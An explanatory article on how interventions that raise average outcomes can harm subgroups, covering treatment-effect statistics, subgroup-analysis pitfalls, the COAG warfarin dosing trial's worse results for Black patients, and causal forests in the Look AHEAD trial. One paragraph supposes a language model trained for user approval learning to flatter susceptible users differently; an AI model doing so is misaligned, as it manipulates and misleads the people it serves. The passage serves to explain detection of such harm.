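# How AI systems that improve average outcomes can harm subgroups, and how to detect and limit it

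## How a gain on average can contain a loss for some

Developers usually judge an AI system by an average, such as a mean test score, a mean rating, or the share of users who return, and they often train the system to improve that average. The average can rise while some of the people it covers become worse off. Statisticians use the term heterogeneous treatment effects when an intervention affects people or groups differently. Subgroup harm occurs when a group has worse outcomes under a system than it would have had under a stated alternative, usually the previous system or no system. Most tools for finding such harm come from medicine and economics.

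Suppose a system has 1,000 users and each user's outcome is scored in points. One new version raises the outcomes of 900 users by 2 points each and lowers those of the other 100 by 8 points each. The mean change is (900 × 2 − 100 × 8) / 1,000 = +1. Another version raises everyone's outcome by 0.5 points. A developer who selects by the mean, or a training process that maximizes it, would pick the first version. This would remain true until the 100 users lost 13 points each, when both versions would have a mean gain of 0.5.

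### Potential outcomes and treatment rules

To say what the 100 users lost, we have to compare their outcomes with what would have happened otherwise. The usual notation gives each person two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because only one of the two outcomes happens for each person. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) uses the textbook name for this problem, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

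Averages are easier to reach. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in outcome between everyone receiving the intervention and no one receiving it. With E standing for the mean over the population,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean difference among people who share given recorded traits x, such as age, first language or kidney function:

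τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

In the example, the average treatment effect is +1. If the records contain a trait that separates the two groups of users, the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is +2 for one group and −8 for the other. A CATE is still an average, though, so a group with a CATE of +2 may include users who are harmed.

A treatment rule, or policy, is a function π that assigns an intervention to each person based on their recorded traits. Write π(x) = 1 for the new version and 0 for the old. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) gives the rule's value, its mean gain over giving the new version to no one, as V(π) = E[π(X)τ(X)]. Giving everyone the new version has a value equal to the average treatment effect, here 1. Giving it only to the 900 who gain, and leaving the 100 who lose on the old version, has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. So when recorded traits identify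 the losers and the rule may use them, sparing the losers also raises the mean. The two aims conflict when the trait is missing from the data, when using it is illegal or too expensive, or when everyone has to get the same version.

Economists who learn such rules from data usually judge them by regret, the gap in value between the learned rule and the best rule in the class under consideration. Athey and Wager's *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) gives methods that guarantee that regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. This regret is "utilitarian", meaning that it is averaged over the population, so a rule with almost no regret can still leave a small group worse off.

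Estimating any of these quantities requires a reason to think that the people who got the intervention resemble those who did not, and randomization provides one. If chance alone decides who gets the intervention, the two groups are alike on average in all traits, including unrecorded ones, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. The same difference among people with traits x estimates τ(x).

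Without random assignment the analyst has to assume what the coin toss would have secured, as Lipkovich, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Modern approaches for evaluating treatment effect heterogeneity*, explain. One assumption is unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded traits, who gets the intervention is unrelated to their potential outcomes. It fails if the keenest users adopt a tool first and nobody measured keenness. The other is overlap, or positivity: at every combination of traits, people have some chance of getting the intervention and some chance of not getting it. If doctors never give a drug to patients over 80, the data hold no direct evidence about its effect at 81. Many kinds of study violate one assumption or the other, as Cai, Kalavasis and Mamali (2025) point out in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*

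Even a randomized trial relies on the "stable unit treatment value assumption". *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator* (2024) states its usual two parts, that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome and that the treatment does not come in different versions. The first part fails when an AI tool helps one job applicant beat another, and the second fails when a developer updates a chatbot halfway through the trial.

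### Three ways an average can conceal a loss

Sometimes the data include the trait that separates people who benefit from people who are harmed, but the analysis averages over it. The Danish trial DANAMI-2 tested 1,572 heart attack patients to compare clot-dissolving drugs with angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the blocked artery through a catheter. Patients did better on average with angioplasty. At a workshop recorded in the National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), the physician David Kent showed the same results split by each patient's predicted risk of death. The high-risk minority benefited greatly from angioplasty, while the low-risk majority did slightly worse with it than with drugs. Every variable used to predict risk was available from the start. A slight difference in one part of a trial this size can arise by chance, so the results are better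 evidence that the average benefit came from a minority than that angioplasty harmed everyone else.

In other cases, no recorded trait identifies the people who are harmed. Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu (2018), in *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, simulated a cancer trial in which the treatment prevented a bad event in 50% of patients, caused it in 30% and made no difference to the other 20%, who had the event either way. They assigned these responses at random, independently of age, disease site and every other recorded trait. The event rate is 70% without treatment and 50% with it. The CATE is the same 20-percentage-point improvement for every kind of patient, so a correct subgroup analysis finds no difference between subgroups. But the two rates would be the same if the treatment helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody. Outcome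 data cannot distinguish these situations and can only show that the share harmed, the proportion of individuals whose outcome is worse with the intervention than without it, is between zero and 30%.

A system can also learn to treat some users differently. For example, a language model trained to win users' approval might learn to detect which users are easy to flatter and answer them differently from others. No one wrote this rule down, and it may depend on cues in the conversation that no database field records. Splitting the results by age or sex reveals the harm only if age or sex correlates with those cues. To find it, a developer has to examine how the system behaves towards different kinds of user, as well as how their outcomes differ.

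### What "harmed" means

People use "harm" for several comparisons, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest is *worse than before*, which means that the group's outcomes are worse than they would have been under the previous system, or under none. A decline since an earlier measurement doesn't by itself show this kind of harm. If a patient's illness advances at the same pace with or without a drug, the patient is worse off than last year, but the drug didn't cause the decline.

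A group can do *worse than other groups* even if it does better than before. Suppose the new version in the opening example gave 900 users 2 points and the other 100 half a point. Everyone would be better off, but a gap of 1.5 points would open between the two groups. Much of the literature on fairness in machine learning is about gaps like this.

*Worse than an available alternative* is an even stricter standard. The candidate that gives everybody 0.5 points leaves no one worse off than before and opens no gap, but 900 users get 1.5 points less than they would have with the other candidate. Medical trials often compare two active treatments, and this is then the only comparison they allow. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one analysis of patients with severe coronary disease. Bypass surgery had better results than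 a catheter procedure overall, but the analysis identified a quarter of patients whose predicted outcomes were better with the catheter. Surgery might still have served those patients better than no treatment.

From here on, "harm" means worse than before unless the text names another comparison.

### Why testing one subgroup at a time misleads

Trial statisticians have for decades distrusted the obvious way to look for harm, which is to split the results by sex, then by age, then by diabetes, and check whether the effect holds in each group. Their standard example is a trial of aspirin.

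ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, tested a month of daily aspirin in some 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. The result was about as clear as trial results get: 804 vascular deaths among 8,587 patients allocated aspirin, against 1,016 among 8,600 allocated none. According to *Astrology, aspirin and your heart*, a web page by SHEU, which retells a radio interview with Richard Peto, one of the investigators, the journal then asked for results by subgroup. The investigators agreed, on condition of adding an analysis by star sign. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers:

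| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns. Chance can exaggerate a benefit in a subgroup as easily as it can hide one. Peto's unit at Oxford, CTSU, publishes a similar table from the earlier ISIS-1 trial, in which the heart drug atenolol cut early deaths by 30% overall and by 71% among Leos.

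A test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Over k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, or 46% for 12 star signs. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) gives a figure of 54% for the 15 subgroups in a trial of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in 4,011 stroke patients. The drug made no difference overall. Among the 271 patients treated within six hours, it seemed to halve the odds of a worse outcome, and animal studies and a small earlier trial supported the idea. A new trial then treated 1,149 patients in the ambulance and found no benefit; its estimate was slightly in the direction of harm. The paper describes five such pairs of stroke trials. Four of the follow-up trials found no effect, and the fifth, run by the manufacturer,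 was stopped early for futility and never published.

A false subgroup finding can keep an effective treatment from people for years. A 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes reported no benefit for women, who made up only 179 of its 585 patients. As Hextrum and Bennett (2018) recount in *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Withdrawing an AI tool from a group on similar evidence could also deprive that group of something that helps them.

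Analysts often test the effect separately in each subgroup and conclude that the subgroups differ if one result is significant and the other is not. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the reporting guideline for randomized trials, calls for a test of interaction instead, because the question is whether the two effects differ from each other. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in which the subgroups did not differ. Interaction tests found a difference in 5% of these trials, as expected, while separate tests found a difference in 7% to 66%, depending on whether the treatment worked overall.

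Interaction tests have the opposite weakness of missing real differences. Suppose a trial estimates its overall effect with variance v. An estimate from half of the participants has variance 2v, so the difference between the two halves has variance 4v and twice the standard error of the overall effect. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as large as the overall effect, and 4 × 25 = 100 times as many to detect one a fifth that size. Brookes and colleagues found the same two factors by simulation.

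The problem is worse for small groups. If the group makes up a fraction p of the participants, the variance of the difference is v / (p(1 − p)), which is about 11v for a tenth of the population. The loss of 8 points in the opening example would still show up quickly once someone split the data by the right trait, because the effects on the two groups differ by ten times the average effect. A loss of half a point would probably go unnoticed. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, a common remedy for false alarms, makes such losses even harder to detect.

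Splitting patients by one trait at a time has another flaw, which a larger sample can't fix. A person may be old, female, diabetic and a smoker, but a comparison of men and women averages over age, diabetes and smoking. DANAMI-2 found the same benefit in every subgroup defined by a single variable, because no single variable separated low-risk from high-risk patients sharply enough. Splitting by every combination of traits doesn't solve the problem either, because ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty.

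### Risk modelling and effect modelling

Peto advised distrusting apparent effects in subgroups, assuming that the treatment reduces risk by roughly the same proportion in everyone, and asking how much risk each patient starts with. Halving a risk of 2% saves one patient in a hundred, while halving a risk of 40% saves twenty. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert panel, turns this reasoning into a method and distinguishes two ways of using many traits at once.

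**Risk modelling** starts with a model that predicts the bad outcome from traits x₁ to xₚ and contains no term for treatment:

risk = f(α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ),

where f turns the weighted sum into a probability. The analyst takes this model from earlier research if a good one exists, or else fits it to the whole trial population, both arms together. Fitting it to the untreated arm alone can create false differences in effect. The analyst then sorts the participants by predicted risk, commonly into quarters, and compares treated with untreated people in each.

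An invented drug in the PATH statement shows how a treatment that helps on average can harm some patients. It lowers the odds of the outcome by 25% but causes a serious complication in 1% of patients, regardless of their risk of the outcome. The average patient's risk is about 7%, and a large trial of the drug would report a benefit. For a patient whose risk is 20%, the drug removes 4.2 percentage points of risk and adds 1, a clear gain. For a patient whose risk is 1%, it removes only a quarter of a point and adds 1. The two effects balance at a risk of about 4%, and under the distribution of risk that Kent and colleagues assume, about 44% of patients are below that level.

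The panel's real example, the RITA-3 trial, is milder. The trial randomized 1,810 patients with acute coronary disease to early invasive treatment or a more conservative course. The lowest-risk half of patients did not benefit from early invasive treatment, while the highest-risk eighth had a very large benefit.

Whether a treatment's benefit varies between patients also depends on the scale used to measure it. In a diabetes prevention trial that Kent described at the workshop, a programme of diet and exercise cut the risk of diabetes by about half in every quarter of predicted risk. The relative benefit was therefore uniform, but the programme prevented far more cases per hundred people in the high-risk quarter. Kent and colleagues want treatment decisions to rest on that absolute difference. The choice of outcome matters as much. Digoxin, a heart failure drug, reduced heart failure admissions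 by about 2 percentage points even in the lowest-risk quarter of patients, but when Kent's group counted admissions for any cause, those patients did worse with the drug than without it.

**Effect modelling** estimates the variation in the effect directly. The model includes the treatment, coded tx = 1 or 0, and its interactions with individual traits:

risk = f(α + β·tx + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + δ₁x₁·tx + … + δₚxₚ·tx).

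A person's predicted effect is the difference between the model's output at tx = 1 and at tx = 0. Each δ lets one trait strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. Machine learning methods such as causal forests, which average many decision trees, also estimate individual effects, but without fixing the form of the equation. Letting the effect vary with many traits creates a multiple-testing problem, because some differences will appear by chance. When Rigdon and colleagues simulated a heart disease trial of 6,000 people with no true subgroups, a regression with interactions produced 448 false subgroups and a causal forest produced 24. These counts are only illustrative because they come from one simulated trial per scenario. The PATH panel was also concerned about false subgroups and recommended effect models only where strong earlier evidence pointed to particular interactions.

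Selby and colleagues collected 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement and modelled differences in effect. They judged 87% of the differences claimed from risk models credible, against 32% of those from effect models. In 19 reports where the treatment had worked on average, credible models identified between 5% and 67% of participants as people who could expect no benefit or possibly net harm. These 19 are the reports that found something important, so the range does not show how common such groups are in trials generally. It also combines patients who gain nothing with patients who are harmed. The comparison between methods calls for some caution too, because Kent is an author of both the PATH statement and the review, and the scoring criteria favour a single score fixed in advance, which is what a risk model has. However, independent results support the complaint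 about effect models. Two teams applied causal forests to data from the same blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied.

Peto's assumption of a constant proportional effect is not always safe either. In 10 of the 23 risk analyses that claimed differences, the relative effect changed with risk too, and in two of those 10, low-risk patients benefited while high-risk patients did not, or may even have been harmed. A risk model can reveal this pattern because the effect varies with predicted risk. It is unlikely to reveal a group that responds badly for a reason unrelated to risk, because that group's members will be spread across all the risk quarters and their results averaged with everyone else's in each.

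## A genetic dosing algorithm for warfarin that did worse for Black patients

The COAG trial compared two algorithms for dosing warfarin, a common blood thinner. On average they performed equally well, but the one that used genetic data did worse for Black patients.

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent clots, mostly in patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) or an existing clot in a deep vein or a lung. The dose patients need varies about tenfold. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so clinics repeatedly test how slowly a patient's blood clots and adjust the dose. The test result is the international normalized ratio, or INR. A higher INR means slower clotting, and for most patients the therapeutic range is 2 to 3. Researchers often judge a dosing method by the percentage of time patients spend in this range.

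The dose a patient needs depends partly on their genes. CYP2C9 codes for a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1 codes for the protein that warfarin blocks. People with certain variants of either gene need less of the drug. Researchers therefore built algorithms that predict a patient's dose from genotype, age and body size, hoping to shorten the risky first weeks of trial and error.

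### The COAG trial

Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, randomized 1,015 patients at 18 US centres to one of two dosing algorithms. The clinical algorithm used traits such as age, body surface area, smoking, diabetes, other medication and whether the patient was Black. The genotype-guided algorithm used clinical traits plus the patient's variants of CYP2C9 and VKORC1. Each algorithm set the dose for the first five days, using one formula for days 1 to 3 and another to revise the dose on day 4, day 5 or both. After that, staff adjusted doses in both groups by the same rules. Capsules hid the dose from patients and clinicians for four weeks.

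Any worse results for the genetic algorithm in COAG are relative to the clinical algorithm, an available alternative, because the trial had no group on a fixed starting dose or usual care.

The main outcome was the percentage of time in range from day 4 or 5 to day 28. The analysis covered 955 patients because 60 withdrew early.

| Patients | Number | Genotype-guided | Clinical | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
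|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 255 | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| All others | 700 | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to 6.6) |
| Everyone | 955 | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Over the roughly 24 days of measurement, 8.3 points is about two days. Black patients in the genotype-guided group also took longer to reach the range and were more likely to have an INR above it, which raises the risk of bleeding. Black patients spent 2.6 points less time in range than other patients with the clinical algorithm, and 13.6 points less with the genotype-guided one.

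### How the loss and the gain cancelled

Black patients made up 255 of the 955 patients analysed, or 26.7%. Weighting each group's effect by its share gives

0.267 × (−8.3) + 0.733 × 2.8 = −2.22 + 2.05 ≈ −0.2,

which is the overall result. The sum also works in reverse. An overall effect of −0.2 and an effect of −8.3 in Black patients imply an effect of (−0.2 + 2.22) / 0.733 ≈ 2.8 in everyone else, as the paper reports.

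The average of zero therefore depended on the share of Black patients in the trial. If the effects in the two groups stayed the same, a trial with 10% Black patients would have shown an average gain of 1.7 points, and one with 40% would have shown an average loss of 1.6 points.

Kimmel and colleagues allowed that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but their subgroup analysis was much better than most. They had named race as a subgroup in advance, balanced the randomization by race, and expected a difference because earlier studies had found that genetic algorithms predicted doses less well for Black patients. Their test of interaction gave P = 0.003.

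The variance formula for small groups gives about the same answer. The standard error of the overall effect, calculated from its interval, is about 1.7 points. For a group that makes up 26.7% of the sample, the standard error of the difference between groups is 1/√(0.267 × 0.733) ≈ 2.3 times as large, or about 3.8 points. The observed difference, 11.1 points, is roughly three standard errors. The trial also tested for interaction by sex, by number of gene variants and by how far the two algorithms disagreed, but multiplying the P value by four to correct for the four tests still leaves it at 0.012. The gain for the other patients is less certain, since its interval includes zero.

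Time in range is a surrogate for the outcomes that matter to patients, such as bleeds and clots. In the first 28 days, 105 patients in the genotype-guided group and 103 in the clinical group had a major bleed, a clot or an INR of 4 or more. There were 4 major bleeds in the genotype-guided group and 10 in the clinical group, a difference that chance could explain. These counts cover patients of all races, and the trial was too small to compare such events reliably. COAG is evidence that the genotype-guided algorithm controlled Black patients' clotting less well, but it doesn't show that anyone bled or had a stroke as a result.

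### The variants the algorithm left out

The genotype-guided algorithm used three variants: CYP2C9\*2, CYP2C9\*3 and one in VKORC1. All three are much more common in people of European descent. Wiley, VanHouten and colleagues measured these and other variants in 1,928 white and 253 Black warfarin patients at Vanderbilt University's medical centre (*Strategies for Equitable Pharmacogenomic-Guided Warfarin Dosing Among European and African American Individuals*, 2017). The table gives the share of gene copies that carry each variant.

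| Variant | Used in COAG | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1 −1639G>A | yes | 38.3% | 10.5% |
| CYP2C9\*2 | yes | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| CYP2C9\*3 | yes | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| CYP2C9\*5 | no | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| CYP2C9\*6 | no | 0% | 1.4% |
| CYP2C9\*8 | no | 0.03% | 7.3% |
| CYP2C9\*11 | no | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| rs12777823 | no | 14.6% | 28.1% |

\*2 or \*3 alleles were present in 36% of the white patients and 9% of the Black patients. The four omitted CYP2C9 variants were more common among the Black patients, 21% of whom carried at least one, compared with 0.7% of the white patients.

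All four slow the breakdown of warfarin. A Black patient with one copy of \*8 needs a lower dose than most people. The algorithm checks for \*2 and \*3, finds neither, and calculates a dose for a person with a normal enzyme, which is too high for this patient. In *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms that exclude genotypes important for African Americans*, Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015) measured the error in 274 African American patients whose eventual dose they knew. A widely used online algorithm overestimated the dose by a median of 2.2 mg a day in carriers of a CYP2C9 variant, 1.2 mg in patients with one copy of rs12777823, and 2.0 mg in those with two. For comparison, the median dose among Wiley's Black patients was 5.8 mg a day.

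Both COAG algorithms took account of race, but a race term can't fix this problem. A simplified dosing model has the form

log(dose) = a + r·Black + b₁G₁ + b₂G₂ + …,

where each G counts a patient's copies of one variant. The coefficient r moves the dose of every Black patient by the same proportion, whether or not they carry an omitted variant. Each b is the same for everyone.

That second restriction causes errors even for the variants in the model, because some have different effects in different populations. Limdi, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Race influences warfarin dose changes associated with genetic factors*, studied 1,357 patients. CYP2C9\*2 was associated with a 20.6% lower dose in European Americans but only a 3.0% lower dose in African Americans. For VKORC1, the reductions were 28.9% and 19.9%, respectively. The variant rs12777823 was associated with a larger reduction in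 African Americans (12.3%) than in European Americans (2.3%).

A model fitted to both groups together estimates a single effect for each variant, and that estimate is closer to the true effect in the group where the variant is more common. In a regression with a race term, a group's weight in the estimate of b is roughly proportional to n·q(1 − q), where n is the number of patients and q is the variant's frequency. With COAG's mix of patients and Wiley's frequencies, Black patients would have 6% of the weight for \*2, although they are 27% of the sample. The pooled estimate would be a reduction of nearly 20%, so a Black patient with \*2 would get much too low a dose. Since few Black patients carry \*2 and many carry an omitted variant, overdosing should be the more common error, which is consistent with the high INRs in COAG.

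### Adding variants and fitting by race

One remedy is to build an algorithm for the patients whom existing ones fit badly. Hernandez and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnicity-specific pharmacogenetics; The case of warfarin in African Americans*, fitted one to data from 349 African Americans, included newly discovered genetic variants, and tested it on 129 other African Americans. It explained 27% of the variation in dose. The standard algorithms of the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) explained 15% with genetic data and 16% without, so the standard genetic data did not improve predictions for these patients. Drozda and colleagues also got better predictions when they adjusted the online algorithm for the missing variants. Limdi and colleagues found that separate models for each race predicted doses better in both groups than one combined model, and recommended using them.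 The discussion of clinical prediction models covers formal tests of whether each group gains from such personalization.

Wiley and colleagues were less encouraging. They fitted 25 models to the Vanderbilt patients, varying the genetic data and the way the model handled race. Four of them show the pattern, with the mean error in mg per week:

| Model | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
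| No genetic data, race term | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| COAG's three variants, race term | 8.8 | 12.8 |
| 19 variants, race term | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 19 variants, separate model for each race | 8.6 | 11.9 |

The three standard variants reduced the error by 2.9 mg a week for white patients and 0.8 mg a week for Black patients. Adding the other variants and fitting the races separately reduced the error for Black patients by another 0.9 mg a week, or 0.13 mg a day. Wiley and colleagues had set 0.5 mg a day as the smallest improvement that would matter clinically, and concluded that neither change was likely to reach it. Hernandez's algorithm did slightly worse than the IWPC's among these Black patients, although the laboratory had failed to measure two of the variants the algorithm uses.

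These errors are averages, and four fifths of the Black patients carried none of the omitted CYP2C9 variants, so any improvement for carriers looks smaller when averaged over everyone. The models did worst for the 26 Black patients who needed less than 21 mg a week, overestimating their doses by 10 to 20 mg. For white patients with similarly low needs, the overestimate was under 10 mg.

In the table, even the genetic model with only three variants predicted Black patients' doses slightly better than the model without genetic data. Missing variants can therefore explain why Black patients gained less than white patients, but on this evidence they don't fully explain why Black patients lost 8 points in COAG. Wiley and colleagues fitted and tested their models on patients from the same hospital, whereas COAG used algorithms developed earlier on other patients. Some of the loss may have come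 from coefficients that didn't fit COAG's patients well. Chance may also have made the measured loss larger, since the confidence interval runs from 2 to 15 points.

These four studies compared predicted doses with the doses patients eventually settled on. None randomized patients to a revised algorithm, and better predictions don't guarantee better control. COAG's genotype-guided algorithm predicted doses as accurately as its designers expected, yet it did not increase the average time in range.

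### EU-PACT and GIFT

A European trial, EU-PACT, reported its results on the same day as COAG and found a clear benefit. It tested for the same three variants in 455 patients. According to the American College of Cardiology's *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014), patients in the genotype-guided group spent 67.4% of 12 weeks in range, compared with 60.3% for standard dosing. Fewer of them had an INR of 4 or more (27.0% compared with 36.6%), and bleeding was about equally common in both groups.

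Only 0.9% of EU-PACT's participants were of African descent, compared with 27% in COAG. Researchers have offered this as one reason for the different results, but it can't be the whole reason. If the effects COAG found for Black and non-Black patients had held in EU-PACT's population, the average gain there would have been 2.7 points, not the 7.1 that EU-PACT found. The upper confidence limit for the gain among non-Black patients in COAG was 6.6 points, which is also below EU-PACT's result.

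The trials also had different control groups. In EU-PACT, control patients aged 75 or under took 10 mg on the first day and 5 mg on each of the next two, and older patients took 5 mg on all three days. A gain over this regimen may come from the genetic data or from the clinical data that the dosing algorithm also uses. Kimmel and colleagues used a clinical algorithm for COAG's control group to separate the two effects.

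EU-PACT had about four participants of African descent, too few to detect a loss like the one in COAG. A hospital that relied on EU-PACT alone would have seen a substantial average benefit and no warning about Black patients.

The GIFT trial compared genotype-guided dosing with clinically guided dosing, as COAG had, but in patients having a hip or knee replaced. *Effect of genotype-guided warfarin dosing on clinical events* (Gage et al., 2017) found that genotype-guided dosing reduced the combined risk of major bleeding, an INR of 4 or more, a clot in a vein, or death. The genotype-guided group had 2 major bleeds and 33 clots, compared with 8 and 38 in the clinically guided group, and no one died. Most of the difference came from high INRs, which 56 patients had in the genotype-guided group and 77 in the other, so GIFT too relied heavily on a laboratory measure.

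GIFT is evidence that genetic data can improve on a good clinical algorithm. But according to *Cardiovascular precision medicine* (2023), the trial added only one gene, CYP4F2, to the variants used in COAG. In Limdi's data, CYP4F2 affected the dose in European Americans but not in African Americans, so adding it did nothing to close the gap that COAG had found for Black patients.

### Guidance and research since the trials

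The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) writes guidelines on using genetic tests to choose drugs and doses. It responded with a 2017 guideline, summarized in *Warfarin Therapy and VKORC1 and CYP Genotype*, that gives different recommendations for adults with and without African ancestry. As of 2024, CPIC had listed no changes to those recommended doses. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* (2021), a study of Latino patients, attributes the separate advice largely to COAG. Self-reported race is a rough guide to which variants a person carries, and the study cautions that disregarding genetic data for Latino patients who report Black race might lead to overdoses, though its groups were small.

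Other guidelines give different advice. A Canadian guideline, as summarized in PharmGKB's *Annotation of CPNDS Guideline for warfarin and CYP2C9, VKORC1*, recommends against testing for \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11. According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* (2024), guidelines from cardiology and thoracic societies do not recommend any genetic screening for patients starting warfarin.

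Newer blood thinners have made warfarin dosing a less pressing problem in rich countries, according to *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics* (2026). But warfarin remains the best choice for patients with mechanical heart valves or severe kidney disease (*Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, 2025), and it is still the main drug of its kind in much of Africa because it is cheap. Yet fewer than 1% of dosing algorithms come from Africa (Asiimwe, Blockman and colleagues, *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of stable warfarin dose*, 2024).

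Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, trained machine learning models on the standard data, the IWPC's records of 6,037 patients, which still lack \*5, \*6, \*8, \*11 and rs12777823. They produced a range for each patient that should contain the right dose 90% of the time. Overall it did so 89.8% of the time, but it fell short for every group of patients recorded as Black or African American. But when they trained two models without patients labelled Black and tested them on those patients, neither model's error rose. This second test therefore reproduced only part of an earlier finding that errors were concentrated in Black and African American patients.

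Finding more variants requires large samples. *Local ancestry-informed GWAS of warfarin dose requirement in African Americans* (2025), a genome-wide study of 340 patients, identified six variants near CYP2C9 and confirmed its main associations in a second group of 309. Asiimwe and colleagues pooled 1,504 patients of African ancestry and calculated that they had a 78% chance of detecting a variant that changes the dose by 1 mg a day if 10% of gene copies carry it, but only a 17% chance if 5% do. CYP2C9\*5, \*6 and \*11 all have frequencies below 2% in Wiley's Black patients, so a search of this size would probably miss other equally rare variants.

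## A weight-loss trial in diabetes and what causal forests found in it

The COAG investigators knew before their trial began which group to check. Often nobody knows, so analysts have to search the recorded traits for groups that respond differently. One tool for this is the causal forest, which combines many decision trees. Several teams have applied causal forests, or similar methods, to Look AHEAD (Action for Health in Diabetes), a large US trial of weight loss in people with type 2 diabetes. One team found that the programme helped most participants but harmed a minority whose diabetes was well controlled. Other teams found that people with well-controlled diabetes gained the most.

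### The Look AHEAD trial

The Look AHEAD trial randomized 5,145 adults aged 45 to 76 who had type 2 diabetes and were overweight or obese. Half entered an intensive programme, described in *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* (Bancks, Pilla and colleagues, 2023). It aimed for a weight loss of at least 7% through a diet of 1,200 to 1,800 calories a day and at least 175 minutes of exercise a week. Participants had weekly counselling for the first six months and fewer sessions after that. The control group could attend three classes a year on living with diabetes, and later one a year.

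The main outcome was the first occurrence of any of four events: death from cardiovascular causes, a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke, or a hospital stay for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). The investigators added angina two years into the trial because the control group was having fewer events than expected.

According to PACE-CME (2019), an education site for cardiologists, people in the programme lost more weight and had better blood sugar than the control group, but they did not have significantly fewer cardiovascular events. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, was 0.95 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.09), where 1 means no difference and lower values favour the programme. The investigators stopped the programme after a median of 9.6 years, when an analysis showed that continuing would be futile.

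One of the trial's planned subgroup comparisons hinted that the effect depended on cardiovascular history. *History of Cardiovascular Disease Intensive Lifestyle Intervention and Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2020) reports a hazard ratio of 1.13 for participants who already had cardiovascular disease and 0.86 for those who did not, but the test of interaction fell just short of significance (P = 0.063). Since no single trait clearly separated people who benefited from people who didn't, analysts turned to combinations of traits.

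### How a causal forest works

A decision tree sorts people into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is HbA1c below 7%?" (HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and a higher value means poorer control.) In an ordinary tree, the tests separate people with high outcomes from people with low ones. In a causal tree, they separate people for whom the treatment has different effects. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, set out the procedure. At each step the algorithm compares the available traits and thresholds and takes the split with the largest value of

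n_L · n_R · (τ_L − τ_R)²,

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of people on the two sides and τ_L and τ_R are the estimated effects there. The product n_L · n_R is largest when the sides are equal, which discourages splits that isolate a few people with extreme results.

Take eight invented people in a trial of a lifestyle programme. The outcome is a health score, and higher is better.

| Person | HbA1c | Age | Programme | Score |
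|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2% | 52 | yes | 4 |
| B | 6.4% | 66 | yes | 6 |
| C | 6.3% | 54 | no | 7 |
| D | 6.6% | 68 | no | 9 |
| E | 7.5% | 51 | yes | 9 |
| F | 7.9% | 67 | yes | 11 |
| G | 7.4% | 55 | no | 5 |
| H | 8.1% | 65 | no | 7 |

The mean score is 7.5 with the programme and 7 without it, so the average effect is +0.5. Splitting at an HbA1c of 7% gives an effect of −3 below it, where treated people average 5 and untreated people 8, and +4 above it, where the averages are 10 and 6. The two effects differ by 7, so the split scores 4 × 4 × 7² = 784. Splitting at age 60 gives an effect of +0.5 on both sides, so that split scores zero. An ordinary tree would choose age, because older people score 2 points higher on average, while people with higher HbA1c score only 1.5 points higher. The causal tree chooses HbA1c, because age predicts the score but not the effect.

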